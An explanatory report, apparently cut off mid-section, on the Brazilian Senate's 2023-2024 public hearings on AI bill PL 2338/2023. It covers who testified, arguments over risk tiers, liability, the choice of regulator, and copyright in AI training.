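# The Brazilian Senate's public hearings on AI bill PL 2338/2023

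## What were the hearings, and who was heard?

Between October 2023 and September 2024, a temporary committee of the Brazilian Senate held 14 public hearings on PL 2338/2023, a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) to regulate artificial intelligence. The bill gives rights to people affected by AI systems and places duties on those who develop and use the systems, with heavier duties where the risk is greater. Academics, regulators, trade associations, companies, civil society groups, artists and one trade union lawyer testified. The committee approved a rewritten text on 5 December 2024. The full Senate passed it five days later and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

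The names, dates and subjects below come from Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official log of the bill's passage. The Senate also publishes verbatim transcripts of the committee's meetings.

### How the bill reached the committee

The Senate already had an AI bill to consider. In 2021 the Chamber of Deputies had passed PL 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck. According to *Parecer*, Senator Gomes's (2024) report to the committee, the bill's ten articles defined AI, set out principles and guidelines for public authorities, and left the detailed rules to each sector's regulators.

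In 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a Commission of Jurists, a group of legal experts, to draft a fuller AI bill. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur, the member who writes the report. Pacheco adopted most of the jurists' draft and filed it as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023. On 15 August, at his request, the Senate created the Temporary Internal Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CTIA) to examine the bill and the other pending AI bills, including PL 21/2020. The CTIA had 120 days to finish but took almost 16 months.

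Participants disagreed from the start about whether the jurists had improved the Chamber's bill or replaced it. At the first hearing, Fabrício da Mota Alves, who had sat on the Commission of Jurists, complained of "a certain climate of antagonism" between supporters of the two texts. He argued that the jurists had built on the Chamber's work, and that the Chamber's vote had already settled whether Brazil should regulate AI at all. His remarks are in Senado Federal's *5ª* (2023), the transcript of the committee's fifth meeting. The following July, two trade association directors were still urging senators to return to PL 21/2020 and build on it.

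### The original bill in three parts

At the same hearing, on 17 October 2023, Schertel Mendes divided the bill into three parts.

One part of the bill sets out principles and rights. The principles include non-discrimination, transparency, reliability, due process and effective human oversight. Responsibility for a system must always fall on a person or a company, never on the system itself. The bill gives anyone affected by an AI system the right to know that they are dealing with a machine, to have the criteria of a decision explained, to contest decisions with significant legal effects, to have a human take part, and to enjoy privacy and freedom from discrimination. Schertel Mendes called this catalogue of rights a hallmark of the bill.

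Another part of the bill sorts AI uses by risk and sets duties accordingly. She said a spam filter can do little harm, while a facial recognition system can lead to someone being imprisoned. She cited a survey by the researcher Pablo Nunes in which 90% of people arrested in Brazil through facial recognition were Black. The bill therefore bans some uses as "excessive risk" and allows "high-risk" uses under extra duties: documentation, tests of accuracy and robustness, controls on data, and measures that make results explainable. The supplier determines a system's category through a preliminary assessment.

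The remaining part covers supervision, which she described as a hybrid. A single authority would coordinate how the law applies across the country, while the existing sector regulators would keep supervising their own fields. In her view, the authority is needed to keep the principles from meaning different things in different sectors, but it could not do the job without the sector regulators.

### Who ran the committee, and how a hearing works

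Senator Carlos Viana chaired the CTIA, and Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut and science minister, was vice-chair. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, decided which amendments to recommend and wrote the successive versions of the text. Pontes said he presided over most of the hearings. He had a stake in the outcome because his own rival text, Amendment 1, was before the committee.

To hold a hearing, a senator submits a written request that sets the subject and proposes guests, and the committee votes on it. Gomes's request covered seven of the ten hearings in 2023. Guests attend in person or by video and speak for about ten minutes each. The public can send questions through the Senate's e-Cidadania website or by telephone, and the chairman reads some of them aloud.

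The format left little room for exchange. Senado Federal's *17ª* (2024), the transcript of the 1 July 2024 hearing, records that Pontes read out questions and comments from 12 people. Two of the seven panellists had already left, and he gave each of the others three minutes to answer and close. No other senator spoke. Pontes said he hoped his colleagues were following, or that their staff would pass the information on.

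### The 14 hearings

| Date | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 17 Oct 2023 | Report of the Commission of Jurists | 5 |
| 18 Oct 2023 | Universities and research institutions | 4 |
| 19 Oct 2023 | Legal and technical foundations | 8 |
| 19 Oct 2023 | Health | 6 |
| 24 Oct 2023 | Regulatory models in Brazil and abroad | 6 |
| 25 Oct 2023 | Innovation, competitiveness, education, jobs | 8 |
| 26 Oct 2023 | Risk, liability, rights and governance | 10 |
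| 31 Oct 2023 | Elections and the spread of information | 9 |
| 31 Oct 2023 | Cybercrime and criminal justice | 5 |
| 1 Nov 2023 | Industry, farming, finance, public sector, courts | 8 |
| 1 July 2024 | Risk categories and risk assessment | 7 |
| 2 July 2024 | The bill in general | 9 |
| 3 July 2024 | Governance duties and impact assessment | 11 |
| 4 Sept 2024 | Self-regulation and good practice | 5 |

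At the hearings, 94 people made 101 appearances, 69 in 2023 and 32 in 2024. Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo and another of the jurists, appeared three times.

Senators gave much looser figures. In the debate of 18 June 2024 (Senado Federal, *16ª*, 2024), Viana spoke of nine hearings so far and Senator Fabiano Contarato of ten hearings with more than 80 guests. Gomes claimed 70 hearings for the committee alone, and later in the same speech "more than 300" hearings and seminars. The log supports ten hearings, and Gomes's 70 looks like a count of speakers.

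The simplest way to sort the speakers is by the post or organisation that the official log gives for each person at each hearing. Academia then includes public research laboratories and university hospitals. Business includes trade associations, chambers of commerce and the newspaper publishers' association. Government includes courts, prosecutors, state-owned companies and one official of the European Commission. Civil society includes think tanks, professional societies, the bar and the bodies that run Brazil's internet. One speaker, Ana Bialer, has two affiliations in the log and counts under the one she said she was speaking for.

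| Type of speaker | 2023 | 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Business | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| Regulators and government | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Civil society and professional bodies | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Creators | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Unions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **All** | **69** | **32** | **101** |

Business and civil society had the same share of speakers across the whole series, but business's share rose from 16% in 2023 to 47% in 2024, while academia's fell from 35% to 13%. No artists or union representatives spoke in 2023, not even on 25 October, when the agenda included AI's effect on jobs.

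Some speakers could be classified differently. The 2023 business figure includes a speaker from a working group of the parliamentary caucus for the service sector, and leaves out two speakers from an international AI association whose membership is not obvious from its name. In 2024, three speakers counted in other categories could arguably count as business: Patricia Peck, a digital law specialist listed as a member of the National Cybersecurity Committee; Luis Fernando Prado, listed as a lawyer and guest professor; and Matthew Reisman of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a Washington policy institute. Moving all three would raise the 2024 business share to 56%, and no plausible reclassification would remove the gap between the two years.

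Official titles also leave out relevant details. By title, the five speakers at the first hearing were three academics, one member of a public council and one head of a civil society organisation, but all five had helped draft the bill as members of the Commission of Jurists. Some speakers' titles also changed between appearances. Peck had appeared in 2023 as president of an institute for digital ethics, and Rodrigo Badaró appeared first as a member of the national council of prosecutors and then, in July 2024, for the bar association.

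### How the 2024 guests were chosen

By June 2024 Gomes had a rewritten text ready, and Viana wanted a vote before the July recess because the committee's mandate ran out in August. Pontes asked for five more hearings. At the meeting of 18 June, he argued that the 2023 witnesses had all addressed the original bill and that the new text was substantially different. He also saw no reason to hurry, since Brazil could watch what other countries did, copy what worked and avoid what failed.

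The first half of that argument is hard to fault, since nobody can testify about a text that does not yet exist. Viana and Gomes suspected another motive for the demand. Viana said that participants in the earlier hearings had already put forward 40 amendments, and asked what could justify another 40 or 50. Gomes found it strange that people who had been heard at every stage were now pressing for postponement. Pontes said that if he asked the private-sector people in the room who wanted another hearing, many would raise their hands. The committee approved his request, no. 2/2024, without opposition.

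Viana then asked Pontes to cut the five hearings to three to speed things up, and all three took place in one week. Five other senators filed six requests to add guests: Daniella Ribeiro, Alessandro Vieira and Vanderlan Cardoso on 25 June, Izalci Lucas on 28 June, and Carlos Portinho on 27 and 28 June. The last two requests came on the Friday before a Monday hearing. Pontes chose the subjects and the original list of guests, but other senators also helped select the July panels.

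Many of the organisations on those panels had already been involved with the bill. In his June report, Gomes thanked, among others, the banking federation Febraban, the AI companies' association Abria, the internet companies' body Conselho Digital and the business group Movimento Brasil Competitivo (MBC) for helping to build the text. He also thanked Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups. All five sent a speaker in July.

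### The panel of 1 July and the complaint about large companies

The hearing on risk categories was the most one-sided of the three in July. Six of its seven speakers represented business: the software association Abes, Abria, Conselho Digital, MBC, the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and the start-up Talisman IA. The seventh was Peck. The list included no academics, unions, or consumer or rights groups. All seven speakers wanted fewer or narrower restrictions, though Bialer, for MBC, accepted the bill's basic risk structure and asked only for adjustments. Pontes told the founder of Talisman that he agreed with him "100%". At the end he described the outcome as an almost unanimous convergence that a rapporteur ought to act on, though the choice of speakers had made that outcome almost inevitable.

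Pontes himself said that people had accused him of "only inviting the big companies to speak". He called this plainly untrue, since a start-up was taking part and the hearings were open to everyone. He was right that start-ups were represented. Talisman is a young Brazilian company, and Abria's chairman, Rodrigo Scotti, said that many of its more than 650 member companies are start-ups. Talisman's founder, Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, also mentioned that his investors include John Hennessy, whom he introduced as Google's global president. But Pontes's reply dealt only with the size of the companies, not with the people missing from the panel. Four of the 12 questions and comments from the public that afternoon were about AI and the work of artists and writers, and another asked how to stop "certain groups" from bending the definition of excessive risk to their own benefit. Speakers from the CNI,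 Abes, Abria, MBC and Conselho Digital answered them.

A second complaint was that some guests appeared with the wrong post or type of organisation. Pontes said a press outlet, which he did not name, had reported this. He said such mix-ups happen and he would have the details confirmed, but he was not very worried because the point was for everyone to take part. The labels matter in Bialer's case because the log lists her first as a member of the National Data Protection Council, which advises the data protection authority, and Gomes's text put that authority in charge of coordinating AI regulation. She told the hearing that she was there for MBC, to give a private-sector view, and did not speak for the council or the authority. Pontes continued to introduce her with both titles, the council first.

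The speakers on the next two days were more mixed. On 2 July the committee heard four speakers from civil society and the bar, two academics, representatives of two trade associations and a lawyer for the union federation CUT. On 3 July it heard four creators, including the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat, and representatives of Google, Febraban, an e-commerce association and two start-ups. Business had 13 of the 27 places across the three July hearings, so the complaint fits the first day far better than the hearings as a whole.

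Gomes read out a revised text on 4 July, the day after the third hearing. The committee then put off its vote, which made time for one more of the hearings Pontes had asked for. This hearing, on 4 September, was about self-regulation. Its five guests were Prado, Reisman, Ronaldo Lemos of the Rio think tank ITS, a lawyer for the CNI, and Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association in Washington.

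## Who argued for and against the risk rules and the regulator?

Most witnesses who discussed the risk rules agreed that a law should be stricter with dangerous uses of AI than with harmless ones. They disagreed about how much the law should specify and who should enforce it. Gomes rewrote the bill between the 2023 and 2024 hearings, so some replies to objections were made months before the objections themselves and were about a different draft.

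### Principles or detailed duties

Bruno Bioni, founder of the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil and one of the jurists, argued for a detailed law at the first hearing. In Senado Federal's transcript of 17 October 2023, he says that a principle of non-discrimination achieves nothing unless the law also gives people explanations, transparency and impact assessments. In his view, a law with some procedure was still a law of principles, and including procedure was a way of taking those principles seriously.

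The opposite view dominated a week later. In Senado Federal's *9ª* (2023), the transcript of 24 October, Loren Spíndola of the software association Abes asked how anyone could regulate a technology without knowing what it would be tomorrow. She wanted principles, plus specific rules for uses such as driverless cars, and said existing consumer, civil, criminal and data protection law already offered redress. She added that ChatGPT would not exist if the bill had been in force, because nobody foresaw it when the bill was proposed. ChatGPT had been public for five months when Pacheco filed the bill, though the jurists did most of their drafting before it appeared. Miriam Wimmer, a director of the data protection authority ANPD, replied that regulatory sandboxes exist for such cases. The bill provided for these sandboxes, which let companies test new products under a regulator's supervision with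 some freedom from the usual rules.

Rodrigo da Silva Ferreira, data protection officer at the state mint, objected that the bill was aimed at risk but defined its scope by technology. A conventional program with a fixed rule against hiring Black applicants would therefore fall outside the bill, despite being plainly discriminatory. He concluded that sector regulators should write the detailed rules, which they could then update. His example is a better argument for widening the definition than for leaving duties out of the law.

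On 26 October, according to Senado Federal's *11ª* (2023), Fernanda Rodrigues of Iris, a research centre on internet and society, said that reports of harm from AI already came daily and that principles and values alone would not deal with it. Shortly afterwards, Rodrigo Badaró of the national council of prosecutors asked whether it might be better to widen the debate and wait for harm to occur, since law usually follows damage.

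### Amendment 1

Pontes wrote his own version of a short law, Amendment 1, in November 2023, and described it at the hearing of 4 September 2024 (Senado Federal, *22ª*, 2024). It handles risk with a table, as aviation safety does. The table scores the probability of harm and its impact from 1 to 5, and has further columns for contributing factors. A committee of regulators, civil society, academics, scientists and business would revise the table periodically. The amendment leaves out subjects that other laws cover, such as crime and copyright. Sector bodies would deal with AI in their own fields, as the electoral court does for elections.

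Pontes said this would make risk classification more objective. Ana Carla Bliacheriene, a professor at the University of São Paulo, had complained in 2023 that the jurists' bill regulated by fear. She said its drafters had skipped the usual steps of risk analysis, such as collecting data and measuring each risk.

But the method requires a measurable failure rate. Pontes, who has worked as a test pilot, told the committee on 26 October 2023 that an automatic landing system must be shown to have about one accident in a billion landings before it may carry passengers. Landings and crashes can be counted, but for a hiring program someone would first have to define what counts as a failure.

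Bioni pointed out that the jurists' bill also allowed risks to be reclassified as the technology changed, with business, civil society and academia taking part. He thought their participation would make it harder for any one interest to capture the process. Patricia Peck objected to this flexibility on 1 July 2024 because a company could invest in a system and then see its risk category change. Her objection would also apply to Pontes's table.

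### Which uses count as high risk

Adriana Rollo, speaking on 26 October 2023 for the International Association of Artificial Intelligence (I2AI), complained that the high-risk list covered whole sectors. She described a Brazilian start-up whose software reads medical reports to shorten the wait between a breast cancer diagnosis and treatment. She said the software makes no diagnosis and carries "zero" risk, but would count as high risk because it is used in health. She wanted sector specialists to judge risk case by case.

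The risk is not zero, since software that misreads a report can delay the treatment it should speed up. The week before, at a hearing on 19 October, Fernando Malerbi, a doctor from the Brazilian Diabetes Society, had distinguished between health uses more carefully. He compared an app that misjudges the nutrients in a photographed lunch with one that misses an eye disease that can blind the patient, and he wanted the rules to treat them differently (Senado Federal, *7ª*, 2023, hearing transcript).

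Leonardo Parentoni, a law professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, proposed that the law should be stricter the more a system replaces a human decision. He would not regulate a phone assistant that suggests a restaurant, even if the restaurant had paid to be suggested, because the assistant only recommends. He would regulate a surgical robot because it acts. Cases between these two are harder to judge. Bioni gave software that filters CVs as an example of a use that calls for extra care. It may only recommend, but a human may never read the CV of an applicant it ranks last.

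By September 2024 the bill included such an exemption, for systems that are not decisive for the outcome. Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council welcomed it and asked for more exemptions, including the EU law's exemption for systems that perform a narrow procedural task. She also called the risk criteria ambiguous and suggested refining them through a consultation, perhaps a public hearing with six months for contributions.

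Christina Aires, the CNI's lawyer, supported a list of what is not high risk. She also wanted the risk lists to be exhaustive and the law not to regulate anything below high risk. She said much industrial AI connects one machine to another and uses no personal data. An exhaustive list would give companies certainty, but it is hard to reconcile with her other argument that technology changes too fast for a fixed law to keep up.

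Ronaldo Lemos of ITS complained at the same hearing that the government's AI plan promotes AI in health while the bill classifies much of its use there as high risk. This is less of a contradiction than he suggested, because a government can pay for AI in hospitals and still want someone to check it first.

### Facial recognition and the bans

Rodrigues asked for outright bans on facial recognition in public spaces, above all for policing, and on predictive policing, which tries to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Schertel Mendes had already told the committee about the racial imbalance in arrests. Rodrigues based her case not only on error rates but also on the racism she said was built into Brazilian policing and criminal justice, which she argued would make any tool used there harm Black people most. She also pointed senators to a technical note in which Coalizão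 Direitos na Rede proposed extending the ban to credit scoring, emotion recognition and autonomous lethal weapons.

Two other speakers on 26 October raised related points but did not answer her argument. Parentoni would require AI in public security to have the highest available accuracy, but police can still point a perfectly accurate camera mostly at Black neighbourhoods. Bliacheriene said that AI can also be used to free prisoners on the day their sentences end.

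Marcela Mattiuzzo of Ibrac, an institute for competition and consumer law, said that developers had trained many facial recognition systems mainly on photographs of white Western men, and that these systems often fail to recognise Black people or mistake them for someone else. Two days earlier, Ferreira had said that the remedy for such gaps is more data on the missing groups. Data protection law restricts much of that data as sensitive, and he wanted the law changed so that the data could be used against bias.

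On 1 July 2024, Peck objected that it was unclear how the limits on remote biometric identification applied to private security. Rodrigues had been talking about the police, so resolving one concern would not have resolved the other.

### The preliminary assessment and the fines

Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, the founder of Talisman, told senators on 1 July 2024 that even a model that sorts cats from dogs would need a preliminary assessment, with fines of up to R$50 million or 2% of turnover for breaking the law. In October 2023, Schertel Mendes had also given the classification of animal images as an example of a low-risk use. Both considered the task low-risk, but they disagreed over whether developers should have to document that assessment.

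Luis Fernando Prado made the fuller case against the paperwork on 4 September. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, he said the bill's text required both the developer of every AI system and the organisation using it to assess it formally and keep the record for five years. He argued that nearly all software would soon contain AI, so companies would need a department to do this. He anticipated the objection that nobody can know a system's risk without first assessing it, and answered that Brazil's data protection law also imposes extra duties in high-risk cases but lets organisations decide how to identify them. Aires proposed a compromise in which companies would assess only the doubtful cases and use the bill's lists to classify the rest.

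Prado's point about records is strong for trivial systems. The fines are less new than Costa-Ribeiro's example might suggest. Lucas Borges de Carvalho of the ANPD had told the committee on 19 October 2023 that the bill's penalties closely resembled those of the data protection law, which companies already had to obey. The figures are also maximums, so they give little indication of what a start-up would pay for a missing form.

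### Rights, explanations and impact assessments

Mattiuzzo objected that the original bill gave people the same rights regardless of a system's risk, with no guidance on how to adapt them. Estela Aranha, then an adviser at the Justice Ministry, replied at the same hearing that the rights were general but the effort required to meet them would vary with a system's impact. She said Brazil needed these rights in an AI law, while the EU did not, because European data protection law already contains several of them, including human review.

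Lang returned to the subject in 2024 and proposed deleting both articles on individual rights, keeping only the duties on high-risk systems. She argued that honouring the rights could force companies to collect more personal data. Aranha's earlier answer still applies, with a qualification. Brazil's data protection law does give people a right to have automated decisions reviewed, but Borges de Carvalho said the ANPD had not yet settled questions about it, including the role of human intervention.

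The objections to the right to an explanation were more technical. Ferreira said the most capable models have billions of parameters and many hidden layers, so a strict duty to explain would push developers towards less capable models. Prado said engineers tell him that if they could explain everything a system does, they would have written ordinary code. He also complained that the 2024 text used "explainability" three times without defining it.

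The right Schertel Mendes had described covered only the criteria behind a decision. A bank can tell a customer which facts counted against a loan application without explaining every parameter in its model. Prado was right to ask for a definition, because the text needed to specify which kind of explanation it meant.

Rodrigues asked for impact assessments that go beyond a checklist, with assessments and audits that test a system before it reaches the market and monitoring afterwards. Cynthia Picolo of Lapin, a policy research group in Brasília, wanted the assessments to cover energy, equipment and the location of data as well. She cited a data centre under construction in Uruguay that would use up to 7.6 million litres of water on a summer day, as much drinking water as 55,000 people use.

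Prado opposed publishing the conclusions of these assessments because they might show attackers where a system is weak. Matthew Reisman of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership had a similar worry about a public database of AI systems, but he asked only for safeguards on confidential data. Such safeguards could address much of Prado's concern while still letting the public learn the assessments' findings.

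### Sixty-nine obligations against 39

On 1 July 2024, Rodrigo Scotti of Abria supported the complaint that Brazil was going further than Europe. He cited Lemos's institute, ITS, which had counted 69 obligations in the Brazilian text and 39 in the EU law.

Without a method behind it, this count is poor evidence that the Brazilian text was stricter. An article with five paragraphs could count as one duty or five, and a duty on both developers and users could count once or twice. The comparison also depends on whether the European figure includes duties that the EU keeps in other laws, as Aranha's point about data protection shows. Scotti presented the count on 1 July to a panel on which everyone wanted lighter rules. On 4 September, Lemos spoke twice without repeating or explaining it, and no other speaker that day used or disputed it.

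Prado's comparison is easier to check because he named provisions. He said the Brazilian bill applied even while a company was still testing a system, lacked the EU law's exemption for open-source software, and required documented preliminary assessments that the EU law does not expressly require. Aires agreed about testing and quoted a CNI director who complained that he would have to program with a regulator sitting beside him.

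Lemos wanted Brazil to copy Europe less. He said the bill adopted the EU's risk rules but not its measures to promote industry, and he compared it to a football team made up only of defenders. Picolo had already answered this criticism in October 2023. She said that creating opportunities was a job for public policy, and that Brazil already had a national AI strategy for that.

### Civil liability

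The original bill imposed strict liability for harm from high-risk systems, so a victim would not have to prove fault. Ferreira argued against this on 24 October 2023 by comparing AI systems to medicines. He said a drug maker does not have to pay for a side effect disclosed in the leaflet, because regulators have weighed the drug's risks against its benefits. Under the bill, however, an operator could still be liable for each wrong prediction by a diagnostic system, even if the system was right more often than a doctor. He added that the state and sellers to consumers already face strict liability under other laws, so the new burden would fall on cases such as a tiny biometrics company selling to a large one.

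Nobody at the hearing answered him. Rollo made the same point about contracts between businesses two days later, and argued that developers should not be liable for what others do with their tools. If someone stabs a person in the street, she said, no court holds the knife maker responsible. Pontes said he liked the example. The comparison works for deliberate misuse, but in the harder AI cases the system fails even though the user does nothing wrong.

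### Who should regulate

| Speaker | Date | Preferred arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas Borges de Carvalho, ANPD | 19 Oct 2023 | The ANPD as key authority |
| Miriam Wimmer, ANPD | 24 Oct 2023 | A central authority working with sector regulators |
| Abraão Balbino, Anatel | 24 Oct 2023 | Existing agencies; too early to choose a certifier |
| Loren Spíndola, Abes | 24 Oct 2023 | Existing regulators, one use at a time |
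| Rodrigo Ferreira, state mint | 24 Oct 2023 | Sector regulators, with government coordinating |
| Cynthia Picolo, Lapin | 26 Oct 2023 | A central body that coordinates sector regulators |
| Marcos Pontes, senator | 26 Oct 2023 | A council drawn from the sector regulators |
| Christina Aires, CNI | 4 Sept 2024 | The sector authority with the most expertise |

Wimmer gave the most complete plan. According to the Senado Federal's transcript of 24 October, she proposed that the government set AI policy and a central regulator interpret and apply the law. Sector regulators would meet in a permanent forum, and an advisory council would represent society. She said the ANPD could take the central role, since it already applied one general law across every sector, but would need the independence that other regulatory agencies have. The ANPD was arguing to expand its own powers.

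Balbino, of the telecoms agency Anatel, thought the committee was taking up questions in the wrong order. He said some AI systems might one day need certification, as medicines do, but people were already arguing over who would certify them before anyone knew which systems those were. He also said new institutions take years to mature, and a rule may go unenforced for five or ten years while its regulator gains experience. Anatel had an interest in the matter, though he did not ask for the leading role.

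Ferreira, himself a technocrat, objected to a central authority on democratic grounds, saying that coordinating the state is a task for elected politicians. Pontes doubted that one agency could employ people who understood every sector. The council he proposed might sit in an existing body, such as the presidency's security office.

Nobody in the table wanted to strip the sector regulators of their powers, but they disagreed about whether one regulator should have the final say when two agencies read the law differently. Picolo warned that without a coordinator the rules would fragment. Aires, arguing against a single authority, raised a problem that a coordinator could help to solve: similar products could end up under different regulators with different rules, which would distort competition.

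She also said the regulated sectors disliked the proposed arrangement, but did not name them. Banking is one of the most heavily regulated sectors, yet no bank or banking association spoke at the October hearing on regulatory models.

### Self-regulation

Most of the five speakers at the September 2024 hearing listed objections to the bill rather than discussing self-regulation. Lemos also criticised the process, saying the Senate had published the submissions to its public consultation only after someone filed a freedom of information request.

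Aires favoured "regulated self-regulation", in which companies bring new uses to the regulator, the regulator raises its concerns, and the two adjust the rules case by case. Reisman wanted codes of good practice to count as evidence of good faith when a regulator enforces the law, and said the bill gave companies too little reason to use sandboxes. The Senate's transcript gives his remarks in a rough simultaneous translation.

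Neither proposed going without a law. Aranha had likewise told the committee in 2023 that self-regulation was necessary alongside binding rules. The disagreement was over how much to leave to self-regulation, and the panel had no speaker from a consumer or digital rights group to argue the point.

Danielly, a member of the public from the state of Rondônia, asked how the bill would make self-regulation effective enough to guarantee ethical and responsible use of AI. Aires answered that a regulator in regular contact with companies would be closer to the technology and could fight abuse better than a fixed law. She did not say what would happen to a company that broke its own code.

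## What did artists, the press and unions ask for, and what did companies answer?

Generative AI systems, which produce text, images, music or speech, learn from huge collections of existing work, much of it copyrighted. By July 2024, Gomes's text included a chapter on copyright, and four creators testified that month to defend it.

### May a developer train a model on protected works?

Brazil's Constitution gives authors the exclusive right to use, publish and reproduce their works. The companies argued that AI training falls outside this right. Igor Luna, a consultant for the digital economy association câmara-e.net, said that AI systems read works to understand language, not to reproduce them. He added that copyright law already lets anyone use the ideas in a work and reproduce short passages. His remarks are in Senado Federal's *19ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência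 Artificial no Brasil* (2024), the transcript of the 3 July meeting.

The distinction is weaker than it sounds, because the constitutional right covers use as well as reproduction, and a developer normally has to copy a work into a dataset before a model can learn from it.

The June 2024 draft largely favoured the authors. It required developers to disclose which protected works they had used in training. Felipe França, director of Conselho Digital, described the rules as a ban on commercial use. Artur Romeu of the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders said they left rights holders free to refuse, or to agree and negotiate payment, alone or collectively.

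### What the creators wanted

Creative industries had set out their demands on 8 April 2024, in a joint letter to senators published by the record companies' association Pro-Música Brasil (2024). The signatories represented music, film and television, publishing, drama and journalism. They asked for consent before training, control over how developers use works, and payment. They wanted any exception for data mining, the automated collection and analysis of works, to exclude commercial training and pass the "three-step test" in copyright treaties. That test limits exceptions to special cases that neither interfere with a work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably harm its author. They also wanted developers to face strict liability and bear the burden of proof in every case, and they wanted no intellectual property protection for AI output.

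The singer Marisa Monte made the artists' general case on 3 July. She said she had taken the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization in Geneva and would send Gomes written proposals on transparency, responsibility, payment and regulation by sector. Roberto Frejat endorsed her speech. He said developers had already mined artists' work without permission, so they should owe the artists an explanation from the start. He thought two years of tolerance for experiments was far too long for generative AI. He also wanted the Culture Ministry, which already regulates copyright, to have the final say, rather than a council of various bodies, many of which have no connection to copyright.

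Andrea Taubman, president of the association of children's authors and illustrators, wanted compulsory payment, with penalties that would apply even while a model was still in training. She objected to a comparison she said the committee had heard, between artists' works and a petrol station that supplies AI, and asked who would fill the tank without the owner's consent and drive off without paying. She may have been referring to Mateus Costa-Ribeiro of Talisman, but two days earlier he had used the petrol station to describe large companies' models, which start-ups like his draw on.

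Fábio Azevedo, president of the dubbing actors' association Dublar, gave the most useful evidence from the creators. He said that online companies were already cloning and selling actors' voices. His members had won contract clauses on security, transparency and compensation from most of the large distributors they work for, but other companies would not negotiate, and he concluded that self-regulation was impossible. The clauses show that people can license training material when both sides know whose voice it is, but not how to license billions of web pages.

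Azevedo also cited a recent decision by the ANPD to stop Meta from mining Brazilians' data. Rafael de Paula Souza, founder of the chatbot company Ubots, told the same hearing that the previous day's news showed Brazil did not need an AI law to protect privacy, apparently referring to that decision. The ANPD had acted under existing law, which supported his argument about privacy. But that law protects personal data, which novels and songs usually are not.

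### The companies' answer

Rodrigo Scotti of Abria argued on 1 July that a model has to read *Memórias Póstumas de Brás Cubas* to understand the richness of Brazilian literature, and that this does not mean it will copy the book. But rules on protected works would not have applied to that novel, because Machado de Assis published it in 1881 and died in 1908. The argument works better for recent writing, since a model trained only on books that old would pick up little of how Brazilians write today. França gave a better example when he said that a model needs Brazilian data to learn that *égua*, literally "mare", is an exclamation in the state of Pará.

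Ana Cecília Oliveira, who handles government relations for Google in Brazil, said that AI learns from varied information much as people do. She feared that new duties would make training more expensive and keep Brazilian culture and regional speech out of the models. None of the three estimated what licences would cost or presented a test showing how much worse a model does without protected Brazilian works.

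They relied more on foreign examples. Scotti and Oliveira cited Singapore and Japan as countries that make training easier. Luna added Israel and the United States, and said all four had allowed training on any publicly available information because they had chosen scientific progress. França was more careful about the United States. He said developers there rely on "fair use", a doctrine that courts apply case by case, and that fair use was also valid in Brazil.

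The Culture Ministry's copyright secretary later contradicted much of this in a presentation published by the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house. The secretary said that Brazil has no fair use, that American courts have not settled the question, and that Japan and the European Union are reconsidering whether their exceptions should cover generative AI. The secretary also argued that companies that train models abroad must still follow Brazilian law to sell them in Brazil. That would reduce local developers' disadvantage if the authorities could enforce it.

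França also proposed a compromise from PL 21/2020, the Chamber's earlier bill. Under its wording, training would not infringe copyright as long as it did not affect the normal exploitation of the work. Learning New York English from episodes of *Friends* would be fine, he said, but using them to write a script for a series would not. The wording is close to one step of the test in the April letter, but it is hard to say what counts as normal exploitation. If authors can sell licences for training, then training on their work for free takes that income from them, even when the model never writes a script.

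### Can developers list what they used?

The companies' practical objection was to the amount of data involved. França said that 80% of the data used for the first ChatGPT came from Common Crawl, an American organisation that had collected more than 250 billion web pages over 17 years. Luna said the draft required developers to know who owned each of trillions of items, even when a system used only a few seconds of a work. He expected developers to avoid protected works altogether because they could not predict the cost, so artists would earn nothing.

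Gomes noted that the industry said it was impossible to identify the works it had mined, yet advertised systems that could process everything in 30 seconds. He also told senators about a composer who answered "A chorus and a few refrains" when a businessman asked what his business model was.

Gomes's comparison confuses recording which files and web addresses a developer collected with identifying who owns the rights to each item. In an amendment to the bill, Senator Mecias de Jesus noted that Brazil has no consolidated public databases of ownership. He proposed deleting one of the payment articles and letting rights holders opt out of training instead. Developers could then use works by default unless authors found out and objected, whereas the April letter had asked for prior consent.

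The software association Abes made the strongest claim in a position paper on 2 December 2024, shortly before the committee's vote. Abes (2024) argued that the copyright rules were the most restrictive in the world and would make machine learning unviable in Brazil. It objected to having to identify every item used in training, to the ban on commercial data mining, and to payment for past use, which it said could force companies to "untrain" their models. It predicted that the rules would also harm start-ups in finance, health and farming that build on these models, and reduce demand for data centres.

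The paper gives no figures for any of this. Its only survey results concern regulation in general, which 60% of European companies see as an obstacle to investment and 55% of smaller ones call their biggest challenge. The paper's main claim is also too broad, because a bank can train a fraud detector on its own transactions, and a factory can train a system on readings from its machines, without using anyone else's creative work. The rules would mostly burden developers of large language, image and sound models.

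That month Abes joined a letter to the Senate from 13 business bodies. The letter, published by the technology association Brasscom as *Nota Multissetorial* (2024), argued more narrowly that the rules would make it impossible to train models on data representative of Brazil. It also said that training does not prevent creative work.

Abes's first choice was to move copyright to another bill. Ana Bialer had suggested the same in July, noting that the Senate already had a bill to revise the copyright law, and Souza agreed. A specialised bill might well produce better rules, but any delay favoured developers, who were already training on the works. Frejat's complaint about past mining would also cover more works by the time a law passed.

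### Should a social media feed count as high-risk?

The June draft's high-risk list included systems that produce, select, recommend or distribute content on a large scale for internet services to maximise engagement and time spent. Social network feeds would therefore be subject to the extra duties for high-risk systems, and the ANPD and the rest of the SIA would supervise them.

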